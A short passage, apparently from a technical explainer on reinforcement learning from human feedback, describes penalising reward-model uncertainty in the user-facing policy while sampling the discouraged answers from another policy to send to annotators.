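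Developers can combine these uses. They could apply an uncertainty penalty to the policy that users see, where a bad answer does harm, and send the answers that the penalty discourages to annotators. They would have to sample those answers from the original policy or from one trained with an uncertainty bonus, because the penalised policy seldom produces them.
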